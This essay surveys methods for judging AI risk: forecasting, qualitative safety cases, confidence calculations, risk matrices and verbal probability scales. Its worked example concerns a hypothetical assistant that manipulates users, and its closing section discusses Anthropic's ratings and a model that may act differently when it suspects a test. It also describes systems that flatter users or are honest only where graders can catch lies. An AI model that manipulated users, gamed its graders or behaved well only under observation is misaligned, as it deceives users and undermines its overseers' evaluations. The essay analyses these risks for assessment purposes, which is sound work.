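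AI models now also have an impressive forecasting record. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Still, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate test.

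A good bot's forecasts about next spring probably deserve about as much trust as a good human forecaster's. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives two typical examples of the questions they were forecasting: how many cars Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Everyone agrees on what the answers to such questions mean, forecasters have past figures to start from, and the results arrive within months. Questions about gradual harms have none of these advantages.

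The team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points. Metaculus needed scores to pick the best ten, and it had them because its questions were answered quickly. A developer that asked 274 bots about gradual disempowerment would have no scores for that subject and no way to find the good ones. It could pick those that had done best on questions about car deliveries, but among humans, at least, short-run accuracy has so far not helped identify whose long-run views to believe.

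AI forecasters may also be relying on human predictions. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters can see the current prediction-market price, which already reflects what many human traders think. *The copier line*, a critical analysis of the benchmark, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none demonstrably beat it. A forecaster can therefore score very well with little independent insight. There is no prediction market on whether the example assistant is weakening its users' judgement, so an AI forecaster would have to estimate that without a price to copy, and its scores don't show whether it can.

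Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI forecasters side by side, and tracks which questions have since been settled. The developer could bring the two kinds of question closer together by doing the same for early signs of slow harm. It might ask what share of a ministry's AI-drafted letters will go out unedited next December, or how many of the assistant's users will ask it for advice on more than 20 personal decisions in a month. After a few years it would know which people and models predicted these indicators well, but it would still need an argument that the indicators track the harm.

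Developers could use AI models to test questions before giving them to panels of human experts. In an afternoon, a model can answer the same question in percentages and in odds, with and without examples, and in fifty different wordings. If its answers vary widely, the question is probably badly written, and the developer can fix it before asking experts to spend a month on it.

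## Arguing for safety without a probability

Suppose the experts' estimates still range from 0.1% to 20% after their discussion, and the developer of the example assistant doesn't trust any single figure in that range. The developer can still write a qualitative argument, which consists of claims, evidence and reasons but gives no overall probability. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the vast majority of safety cases about misaligned AI use qualitative arguments. They write from the standpoint of safety assurance, the discipline that checks aircraft and nuclear plants, where such arguments are also accepted.

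### Laying out the argument

A qualitative safety case starts with a top claim and its context, such as the version of the product and the people who will use it. The developer breaks the top claim into sub-claims, supports each with evidence, and lists any assumptions it made without evidence. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt that the evidence supports it.

Long cases are hard to follow in prose, so engineers often draw them in goal structuring notation (GSN). In the version that Clymer and colleagues use, rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, the reasoning that connects a claim to the sub-claims below it. The evidence goes at the bottom. By 2014, about three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

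Drawing the diagram makes missing reasoning easier to spot. If a record of 10,000 test conversations is used as evidence for the claim that "the assistant rarely manipulates people", somebody has to explain why the record supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for resting the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, without arguing why the evidence supports it.

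### Four types of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four types, which they illustrate with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is a baby and can't steal anything. In a control argument, the robber is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could take the diamond but doesn't steal. In a deference argument, the head of the security company considers the diamond safe. For AI, the security expert's counterpart is another AI system with a good record of judgement. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the types in roughly this order as AI becomes more powerful.

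For an inability argument, a red team of testers lists the ways in which the system or its users could cause the harm. They then design proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them couldn't cause the harm in any of those ways. The developer trains the system on examples of people doing the tasks, in case it has an ability that ordinary questions don't reveal, and shows that it still fails. The developer also has to argue that the system won't acquire the ability after release, and that the testers are about as inventive as the people who might misuse the system. This last claim is hard to prove, so Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, meaning that the system should fail even much easier versions of the tasks.

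A trustworthiness argument needs evidence that the system behaves well wherever testers can judge it reliably, and a reason to think this will continue after release. Rare failures are one obstacle, because a fault that never appears in testing can still turn up every week in a product with millions of users. Another is distribution shift, where real use differs systematically from the tests. For example, a system that has learned to please its graders may be honest only on questions where a grader could catch a lie.

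Inability arguments about manipulation are already hard to defend, because a chatbot that explains things well is probably also good at misleading people. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which proposes a safety case for AI systems that might manipulate their developer's staff, makes a similar point about sufficiently advanced systems.

### A case for the example assistant

The developer's top claim is that in the year after release, the assistant does not substantially increase harmful manipulation of its users. The context has to define "substantially". The developer might define a substantial increase as more than 1 user in 1,000 making a decision that they would not have made with an ordinary search engine and would disown if they knew how the assistant had influenced them. With 10 million users, the claim would still hold if up to 10,000 of them were manipulated in this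 way. Nobody can count these people directly, but the definition makes clear what the evidence has to address.

The evidence below is invented, but a developer could collect all of it:

| Type | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Without instructions to do so, the assistant manipulates users in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations | An AI grader found 3 cases in 10,000 simulated conversations |
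| Control | Monitoring catches customers who instruct the assistant to manipulate people | Outside testers built 60 slanted voting guides, and monitoring caught all 60 |
| Inability | Even when the assistant tries to manipulate people, it rarely succeeds | In an experiment with 600 people, it did not persuade significantly more of them than a leaflet did |

The developer also assumes that real conversations resemble the simulated ones, and that manipulation can come only from the assistant or from a customer's instructions. If all of this is true, the top claim looks reasonable. A critic then tries to defeat it.

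The developer first withdraws the inability claim. An experiment with 600 people is too small to rule out a large effect, and AI models out-persuaded champion debaters in much bigger experiments. A larger study would probably weaken the developer's case further.

The assistant has 2.6 billion conversations a year, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 2.6 million attempts at manipulation. To keep the number of victims within 10,000, fewer than 1 attempt in 260 could succeed. The developer has just withdrawn its only evidence about the success rate, so it can't show that the rate is that low.

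The developer can repair this with a stricter trustworthiness claim of at most 1 attempt per 100,000 conversations. That rate would mean 26,000 attempts a year, and the top claim would hold even if a third of them succeeded. By the rule of three, supporting the stricter claim takes 300,000 simulated conversations with no cases, which is affordable because simulated users are cheap. But the assistant could fail this test. If 1% of the conversations were about policy and the assistant used manipulative tactics as often as Gemini did when it was only supposed to help, the test would find about 57 cases. Suppose the grader flags 300 conversations, and people read them all and find every one innocent.

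The critic then asks about the 299,700 conversations that the grader didn't flag. If people read 3,000 of these and find no manipulation, they have shown only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged conversations are manipulative, which is a hundred times too weak. A better check is to plant 300 manipulative conversations among the others. If the grader catches them all, it probably misses less than 1% of manipulation of the kinds planted. The objection still applies to unfamiliar kinds, and there may be quite a few of those, since experts and the public barely agree on what manipulation looks like.

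The control claim holds up better. Monitoring caught all 60 slanted guides in testing, but it could still miss up to 5% of such guides. If 20 campaign groups each tried three times in a year, three guides might get through. At the earlier estimate of 2,000 changed votes per guide, they would mislead 6,000 people. That is within the limit, provided that real campaign groups are no cleverer than the testers. But it leaves room for only 4,000 other victims, so the total would stay within the limit only if no more than about 15% of the assistant's own attempts succeeded.

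The critic also finds a route that the developer missed. The assistant searches the web, and somebody could publish slanted articles for it to find and repeat. This requires no instruction from a customer, so the assumption about where manipulation starts was false. The simulated conversations had no web access, so they could not have revealed this route. The developer can add a sub-claim and a test for it before release.

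It can't deal so easily with the objection that simulated conversations last a few minutes, while people will use the assistant for a year. The eight-week experiment on covert persuasion was too short to settle this, and nobody has a year of data on an unreleased version.

After much repair work, the developer still has no answer on unfamiliar kinds of manipulation or on long use. It could narrow the top claim to the first three months of use and to tactics the grader has been shown to recognise, which would make the claim much weaker but more likely to be true.

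### The same attempt for gradual disempowerment

Now suppose the developer claims that the new version does not substantially add to gradual disempowerment. The developer would struggle to write the context for this claim, because there is no agreed measure of lost influence to replace "1 user in 1,000".

Even with such a measure, none of the four types of argument would work well. The obvious proxy tasks for an inability argument are office tasks, which the assistant passes because customers pay for it to do them. Clymer and colleagues already expect inability arguments to fail for systems that can automate half of all cognitive work, since these would probably also have some dangerous abilities. In gradual disempowerment, the risk comes directly from the ability to do the work.

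A trustworthiness argument has the opposite problem. The developer might have excellent evidence for the sub-claim that the assistant is honest and follows instructions, but a ministry can still use that assistant to replace the staff who read citizens' letters. The top claim can then be false even though the sub-claim is true. More testing won't help, because the defeater applies to the inference from the sub-claim to the top claim, not to the evidence.

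To make a control argument, the developer could limit how many of a ministry's letters the assistant may answer, but the ministry could send the rest to a competitor's product. Asking an AI adviser whether society relies too much on AI would add to that reliance, because it would hand another judgement to AI.

The developer can defend only a much smaller claim, such as "a ministry that uses the assistant could stop using it within a month". The ministry could test this by having its staff answer all letters without the assistant for one week each year. The claim is false if they fall hopelessly behind. If they cope, the ministry learns something useful about its own dependence, but nothing about wages, culture or any other ministry.

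### A safety case that missed the danger

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract from *The Nimrod Review* published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review of the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, according to the findings reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report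 Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Writing the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that the review also called it "archaeological" because the team dug out old documents to show that the aircraft was safe when it should have been looking for gaps.

The Nimrod safety case in effect assumed its conclusion, and the reason for assuming it was weaker than it sounds. By the rule of three, even 30 years without a fatal fire would show only that the yearly chance of one was below about 10%.

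The assistant's developer could repeat the mistake by writing that 10 million people used the previous version without coming to harm. This would be even worse evidence than the Nimrod's record, because covert influence, unlike an aircraft fire, can go unnoticed.

### Bias in writing the case

In 2011, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued that a team assigned to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. This confirmation bias can affect even an honest team. Leveson also warned, as Clymer and colleagues report, that safety arguments often leave out important dangers and that evaluators may not notice. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

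*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes how the bias might affect AI developers. A team that hopes to find no dangerous ability may choose proxy tasks that are harder than the real ones, so that the system fails them. In the manipulation case, the developer could get a similar result by testing persuasion only on food supplements, where Gemini did relatively badly, and leaving out investments, where it did well.

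Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases rely too heavily on testing a finished model. They say AI developers mostly present a system as safe because they looked for problems at the end and didn't find any. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the tests before release are only one part of the argument for its safety. For the example assistant, a record of its training would provide earlier evidence. If the training rewarded answers that users liked, and users like flattery, the developer has reason to expect the assistant to flatter users even before running any test.

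Missing hazards are harder to fix by revising the argument, since nobody tests for a danger that isn't on the list. Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases don't aim to build a full set of scenarios or to estimate likelihood and severity, so they can't replace methods that do. The developer would have been more likely to find the slanted web articles if it had drawn a fault tree before writing its claims.

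### Independent review and the counter-case

The usual remedy is to bring in people who want to find mistakes. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, where the defence lawyer need not be impartial because the prosecutor is biased the other way. They suggest that the team first attack its own case, for instance by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Experts elsewhere in the company would then attack it, followed by outsiders, and the team would revise the case after each round. They cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. A person involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong urge to confirm that the system was safe.

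The Nimrod case shows that a nominally independent adviser is not enough. QinetiQ had that role, and according to Human Factors 101, the review expressed regret that neither QinetiQ nor the ministry had asked "some intelligent questions". Reviewers who check only whether the documents are in order can miss flaws in the safety argument.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that a group of outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. The regulator would read it alongside the safety case and hear the two sides debate. Regulators could fund the critics so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

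The term "risk case" comes from Haddon-Cave, who wanted risk cases to replace safety cases so that people would concentrate on what could go wrong. He also wanted them to be short and easy to understand, with as little paperwork as possible, as Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* describes. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that Clymer and colleagues say little about how theirs would work. The second criticism is fair, but the first seems less relevant because the ministry rejected a replacement for the safety case, while Clymer and colleagues propose a second document by different authors.

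The Assurance 2.0 method builds the search for objections into the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe the current version of their method in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. Critics attach objections, called defeaters, to particular claims, and the developer has to answer each one with an argument and evidence. Until it does, that claim and every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim, count as unsupported. A single unanswered defeater about long-term use would therefore leave the whole manipulation case unsupported, however good the rest was.

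The developer may accept a defeater as a "residual doubt" if it can show that the risk is negligible, or that the risk is minor and the number of similar doubts is manageable. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is minor warnings from a program that checks software, where ten might be acceptable but a hundred would not.

This approach is difficult to apply to unfamiliar harms. Barrett and colleagues describe a developer that can't test for unknown kinds of cyberattack and promises to monitor for them after release. Critics will doubt that anybody can monitor for something unknown. To accept this as a residual doubt, the developer must still assess the risk from attacks it can't describe, which was the original problem. The assistant's developer would face the same problem if it promised to watch for unfamiliar kinds of manipulation. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more,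 meaning the ability to limit the damage and recover from it.

### Putting a number on the argument

The simplest way for a developer to estimate its confidence in a finished safety case is to give each sub-claim a probability of being true and multiply them. With five independent sub-claims at 95% each, confidence in the conclusion is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. To reach 99%, each sub-claim would need a probability of about 99.8%.

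The 77% figure assumes that the five sub-claims are independent. Without that assumption, confidence that all five are true could range from 75%, if no two could be false together, to 95%, if they were always true or false together. Independence is therefore close to the worst case. The developer would still need good evidence that the sub-claims tend to be true or false together before claiming much more than 77%.

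Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fragment of a cybersecurity case, which argued that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. The fragment had only seven components, but each needed about 99.3% confidence for the overall confidence to reach 95%. With more modest illustrative figures, such as 60% for detecting every such attack within a day, the overall confidence was about 20%, or zero under a more cautious method that adds up the doubts about each component.

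They also used one small language model to simulate 50 experts, who estimated how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The results barely changed when the researchers repeated the exercise, but the estimates were too close together to help much in deciding which defeater to address first.

Multiplying confidence levels also penalises thoroughness. If the developer discovers the web-article route and adds a sub-claim about it with 95% confidence, the calculated confidence in the overall case falls, even though the case has improved. A developer that overlooked the route would get a higher score.

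More sophisticated techniques also have problems. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the results remained plausible. Nine of the twelve techniques gave implausible results. The inventors of two others had published no worked example that could be reproduced, and the example for the remaining technique wasn't suited to the test.

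For an example system with 21 hazards, Graydon and Holloway replaced the good evidence about one hazard with evidence that pointed strongly towards danger. The overall score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable. They then merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence about it, and the score dropped to 0.08. When they used another technique and cut confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell from 90% to 86%.

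An assessor could easily run into the first of these problems with the example assistant. If the assistant gives fair answers on 20 subjects, including cooking and football, but slanted answers on elections, an overall score may hide the slant on elections, which is the result that matters.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these techniques rely too heavily on a formula. In Assurance 2.0, people first check the logic and resolve the defeaters, and calculate only if the argument passes. If they found strong evidence of danger from one hazard, they would stop before computing a score. Bloomfield and Rushby's own calculation also accounts more sensibly for doubts about the list of hazards. In the second example, it gives 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 76.5% when that confidence is 85%.

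They also no longer recommend multiplication for general use, and instead choose the formula according to how the sub-claims relate. Multiplication remains correct where each step depends on the one before, as in Barrett and colleagues' fragment, where a developer can't respond to an attack that it hasn't detected. They take a weighted average when sub-claims cover separate hazards, and multiply the doubts when two independent lines of evidence support the same claim. For example, if testing gives 95% confidence and a separate analysis gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

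They then multiply the combined figure by their confidence that the two lines of evidence are independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result drops to 89.5%. This seems too harsh, since testing alone would still give 95% if the other analysis added nothing. But the worry about independence is sound. The assistant's developer might use both simulated conversations and an audit of real ones to support its claim that the assistant is trustworthy. If the same AI grader reads all of these conversations, a tactic it can't recognise will go unnoticed in both sets.

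The reply deals with the counterexamples, but much now depends on the earlier judgement that the argument is sound, which people make without a formula. Graydon and Holloway proposed checking whether different assessors reach similar results and whether low confidence correlates with more accidents. Researchers could already run the first check on the manipulation case, but the second needs a record of accidents, which these harms lack.

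A confidence figure can still show how much depends on the argument being right. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the risk if the argument is correct with the risk if it is wrong, weighting each by its probability. Suppose the assistant's developer is 77% confident in its case, and the assistant manipulates 0.1% of users if the case is right and perhaps 5% if it is wrong. The expected share is 0.77 × 0.1% + 0.23 × 5%, or about 1.2%. That is roughly 123,000 people, compared with 10,000 in the top claim. About 94% of that total comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so most of the estimate depends on the 5% figure, which is a guess.

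## Rating risk in words and matrices

The developer of the example assistant now has answers from an expert panel that range from 0.1% to 20%, and a safety argument it is 77% confident in. The board, the regulator and the press will mostly see a rating rather than the answers or the argument, and the EU Code allows that rating to be a single word.

### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to write the warning, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official later asked him what the phrase meant. Kent had meant a chance of about 65%, but the official had assumed something much lower. When Kent asked his colleagues, who had all approved the same wording, what odds they had in mind, their figures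 ranged from 20% to 80%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to prevent this by defining its terms as probability ranges. In its reports, "unlikely" means 0–33%, "very unlikely" 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed people sentences from one of these reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. People's answers were consistently closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Answers also varied a lot from person to person, partly in line with people's politics and their views on climate change. If people read reports on AI the same way, enthusiasts and critics could infer different probabilities from the same statement that "manipulation is unlikely".

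In the same experiment, people who saw the range printed beside the word gave answers that were more consistent and closer to the official meanings. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages.

The numerical range for a probability word has to be in the same sentence as the word. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested 924 people on the scale that US intelligence agencies use. The share of interpretations that matched the official meaning was 32% when people had no guide to the words, and 66% when the numbers followed each word in brackets. Putting the numbers in a separate table that readers could open, or in a box that appeared when they pointed at the word, didn't substantially help. Most developers who define their terms would probably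 do it in a separate table.

A third of the interpretations were wrong even when the sentence included the numbers. Official scales also differ. American intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" to mean 5–20%, so a 3% risk is too small for that label in their reports, but the IPCC would call it "very unlikely".

Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating environmental risks*, found that people take a word like "unlikely" to mean a higher probability when it describes a more severe event. So if the developer calls both a slanted recipe and a stolen election "unlikely", readers may think the stolen election is more likely.

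A number can be ambiguous too. "A 1% risk of manipulation" could mean that the assistant manipulates 1% of its users (100,000 people) or that it manipulates users in 1% of its conversations (500,000 a week). It could also mean a 1% chance that manipulation changes an election this year. The developer has to say what the 1% refers to.

### How a matrix can reverse a ranking

Companies often combine two ratings in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour or a label. The simplest version has four cells:

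| | Loss below 50 | Loss of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability of 0.1 or more** | Medium | High |
| **Probability below 0.1** | Low | Medium |

Suppose risk A has a probability of 0.09 and would cause a loss of 49, while risk B has a probability of 0.11 and would cause a loss of 10. A falls just below the matrix's dividing lines for both probability and loss, so the matrix rates it low. B is slightly above the probability line and far below the loss line, so it gets a medium rating. The matrix therefore ranks B above A, even though A's expected loss is 0.09 × 49, or about 4.4, and B's is only 1.1.

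Hardly anyone would choose to fix B before A, because A is almost as likely and nearly five times as bad. This objection to the matrix holds even though multiplying probability by loss is a debatable way to compare risks, as Kaplan and Garrick pointed out.

Tony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that this kind of error is built into the format. Every cell covers a range of risks, and the ranges overlap. In the matrix above, a "low" risk can have an expected loss of up to 5, while a frequent but mild "medium" risk can have an expected loss close to zero. Adding cells shrinks the overlaps but doesn't eliminate them. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

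Matrices do worst when common harms are mild and severe harms are rare. For example, a matrix might divide probability at 0.5 and loss at 50, and each risk's probability might be 0.75 minus a hundredth of its loss. A risk with a loss of 10 then has a probability of 0.65, a medium rating and an expected loss of 6.5. A risk with a loss of 35 has a probability of 0.40, a low rating and an expected loss of 14. In fact, every low-rated risk has a larger expected loss than every medium-rated one, so a company that dealt with the medium risks first would do worse than one that chose at random. Real risks won't fit this formula exactly, but the example assistant probably nudges people far more often than it changes an election.

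Rare catastrophes cause a different problem. One of Cox's conditions for a sensible matrix is that every red risk should be larger than every green risk. A cell for "catastrophic" harms with a probability between 0 and 1% includes both a 0.9% chance of catastrophe and a one-in-a-billion chance. The latter may well be smaller than some green risk elsewhere in the matrix, so colouring the cell red as a precaution would break Cox's rule. Colouring it amber would understate the 0.9% risk. Any entry for gradual disempowerment in a one-year assessment would probably end up in this cell.

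Assessors can also disagree about the inputs. The voting guide from earlier might change 2,000 votes, with a range from 200 to 4,200. If the matrix divides mild from severe at 1,000 votes, the harm is severe by the central estimate but mild by the bottom of the range, and the colour doesn't show which figure the assessor used.

People who use matrices usually reply that they never meant them as calculations. A team can place forty hazards on a grid in an afternoon, see where members disagree, and decide which hazards deserve a proper study. This is useful, especially at the start, when the team might otherwise have no list at all. Cox recommended using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements behind each rating.

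The defence works better for discussion than for screening. A wrong "medium" makes some extra work for the team, but a wrong "low", which risk A got, is worse because the team may never look at that hazard again. It would be safer to screen by checking how bad the worst risk in each cell could be. In the first matrix, a risk in the low cell could have an expected loss of almost 5. If the company wouldn't accept an expected loss above 2, a "low" rating isn't enough to drop a hazard from the list.

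### Keeping likelihood apart from the strength of the evidence

Suppose the developer rates both covert political influence and a server failure as "unlikely". It has years of records to support the server rating, but only a few experiments and an argument to support the influence rating. Using the same word for both hides this difference, which also led people in Ellsberg's experiment to prefer the urn bet with known odds.

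The IPCC rates confidence and likelihood on separate scales. According to its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), authors describe the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to assign a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". They normally give a likelihood only when they have high confidence.

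The likelihood words are too coarse for most safety work. Simulating the voting-guide chain gave annual probabilities from about 1 in 37,000 to 1 in 360. Both ends of that range are "exceptionally unlikely", the IPCC's lowest category, although one is about a hundred times the other. A limit of 0.1% a year falls within the same category, so the words can't show whether a product meets it.

Readers may also mistake "low confidence", which means that nobody knows much about the risk, for "low risk".

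In *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1990) proposed a more detailed format called NUSAP, which describes any important figure in five parts: the *numeral*, its *unit*, the *spread* around it, an *assessment* of how reliable it is, and its *pedigree*, meaning how people arrived at it. Later users of the method often score pedigree from 0 to 4 on several questions: how closely the measure matches the quantity of interest, how much direct data there is, how good the method was, and whether anyone has checked the result against independent observations.

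For the number of votes that a slanted guide would change, the entry might read:

- **Numeral:** 2,000
- **Unit:** votes changed by one undetected guide with 20,000 undecided users
- **Spread:** 200 to 4,200
- **Assessment:** more likely too high than too low, because people may hold firmer views about candidates than about social media, the subject of the experiment
- **Pedigree:** match 1, data 2, method 3, independent checks 0

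Someone else might give the match a 2, but hardly anyone could give the last item more than 0, since no one has compared the estimate with a real election. Adding the scores to get "6 out of 16" would lose this information, much as an overall confidence score can hide one dangerous hazard.

The developer can now replace its original rating for this scenario, which was "unlikely, high impact":

| | Covert political influence through a slanted voting guide |
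|---|---|
| **Event** | Within a year of release, a guide built on the assistant changes the result of a regional election |
| **Likelihood** | Three experts gave 0.1%, 1% and 20% |
| **Consequence** | A candidate who would have lost takes office |
| **Evidence** | Limited: one small experiment on another subject, and 60 mock guides built by testers |
| **Agreement** | Low: the highest answer is 200 times the lowest |
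| **Would raise the rating** | In a trial with an imaginary election, the guide moves more than 20 points of the vote, or monitoring misses any of the next 60 mock guides |
| **Would lower the rating** | The same trial finds a shift of less than 2 points |

By the IPCC's standards, the developer should probably leave out the likelihood because confidence is so low. But printing all three answers still seems better than hiding the disagreement.

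The last two rows matter most because they commit the developer in advance, and the 20-point and 2-point marks give critics something to dispute. If the developer had written only "unlikely, high impact", it could have kept that rating whatever the trial found. The table is longer than the rating, so a busy director will want a summary, but shortening it to "unlikely, high impact" would waste most of the work.

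### A year of "low" and "very low"

These problems appear in Anthropic's published ratings. The ratings cover catastrophic harm from misaligned models, not the manipulation of ordinary users, but Anthropic similarly lacks past cases to draw on.

| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
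| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

The first of these ratings, "very low but not negligible", was defined only in words. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, it meant that the models posed no "significant risk" of autonomous actions that "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe. To judge how low "very low" is, a reader must therefore interpret both "significant" and "significantly".

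In April, Anthropic judged that the risk had risen but was still "very low". This is what Cox called range compression, where one label covers quite different risks. Anthropic did mention the increase, which readers could not have learned from the label alone.

In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the report on Mythos 5, which had described the risk as "low" when the main text rated it "very low". Such a slip is easy to make and hard for readers to notice. If the summary had given 5% and the text 0.5%, more people would probably have asked which was right.

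By August, the actual rating was "low". Anthropic said it changed the rating because of "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

A company can reasonably raise its risk rating because it has become less sure of its estimate. Suppose it is 99% sure that the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%, and otherwise thinks it is 2%. The average is 0.03%. If an incident makes the company only 90% sure, the average rises to 0.21%, seven times as high, even though neither of the two possible figures has changed. But a reader who sees only the new label can't tell whether the models have become more dangerous or the company has become less sure about them. The company would address the first problem by changing the models and the second by improving its tests. Separate scales for danger and confidence would show the reader which had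 changed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which set out the August rating, also grades the claims behind it in words. It rates severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely". Two of the four supporting claims rate it as "unlikely" and two as only "somewhat unlikely". Four weaker claims can support a stronger one if they rest on separate evidence. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" 35%, and each figure is what someone who started at 50% would conclude from that piece of evidence alone. If the four pieces are independent, the combined probability is about 2%. If they all depend on the same assumption, such as that models can't hide what they are doing, it might stay near 20%. Readers can't check this calculation when the ratings are given in words rather than numbers.

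### What would have changed the rating of Mythos 5.2

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic's decision to keep the rating at "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2. But he called such assessments "ultimately a function of vibes". In his account, the company collects a lot of data, the scores go up a bit, and then people decide whether the model has crossed a line. He thought this usually led to good decisions.

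His complaint is clearest in the biology tests. No expert team working with Mythos 5.2 produced a plan that scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment too, but wanted to know what score would have reversed it, since a 3 is more reassuring if the cutoff is 8 than if it is 4.

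For misalignment, it would help to observe how Mythos 5.2 acts when it doesn't suspect a test. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, the model's internal signals suggested that it regarded the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how these suspicions changed the model's behaviour. The "low" risk rating is too optimistic if Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it thinks someone is watching, but it might be too pessimistic if the model misbehaves in tests because it takes them for harmless exercises.

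Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, is a more testable rating because people can try to measure it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that internal measures did not show such a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Mowshowitz gives METR's later estimate of the speed-up as about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. That leaves it unclear whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but both sides know what the threshold is.

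Outsiders still couldn't settle the matter themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment rating under tighter limits. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

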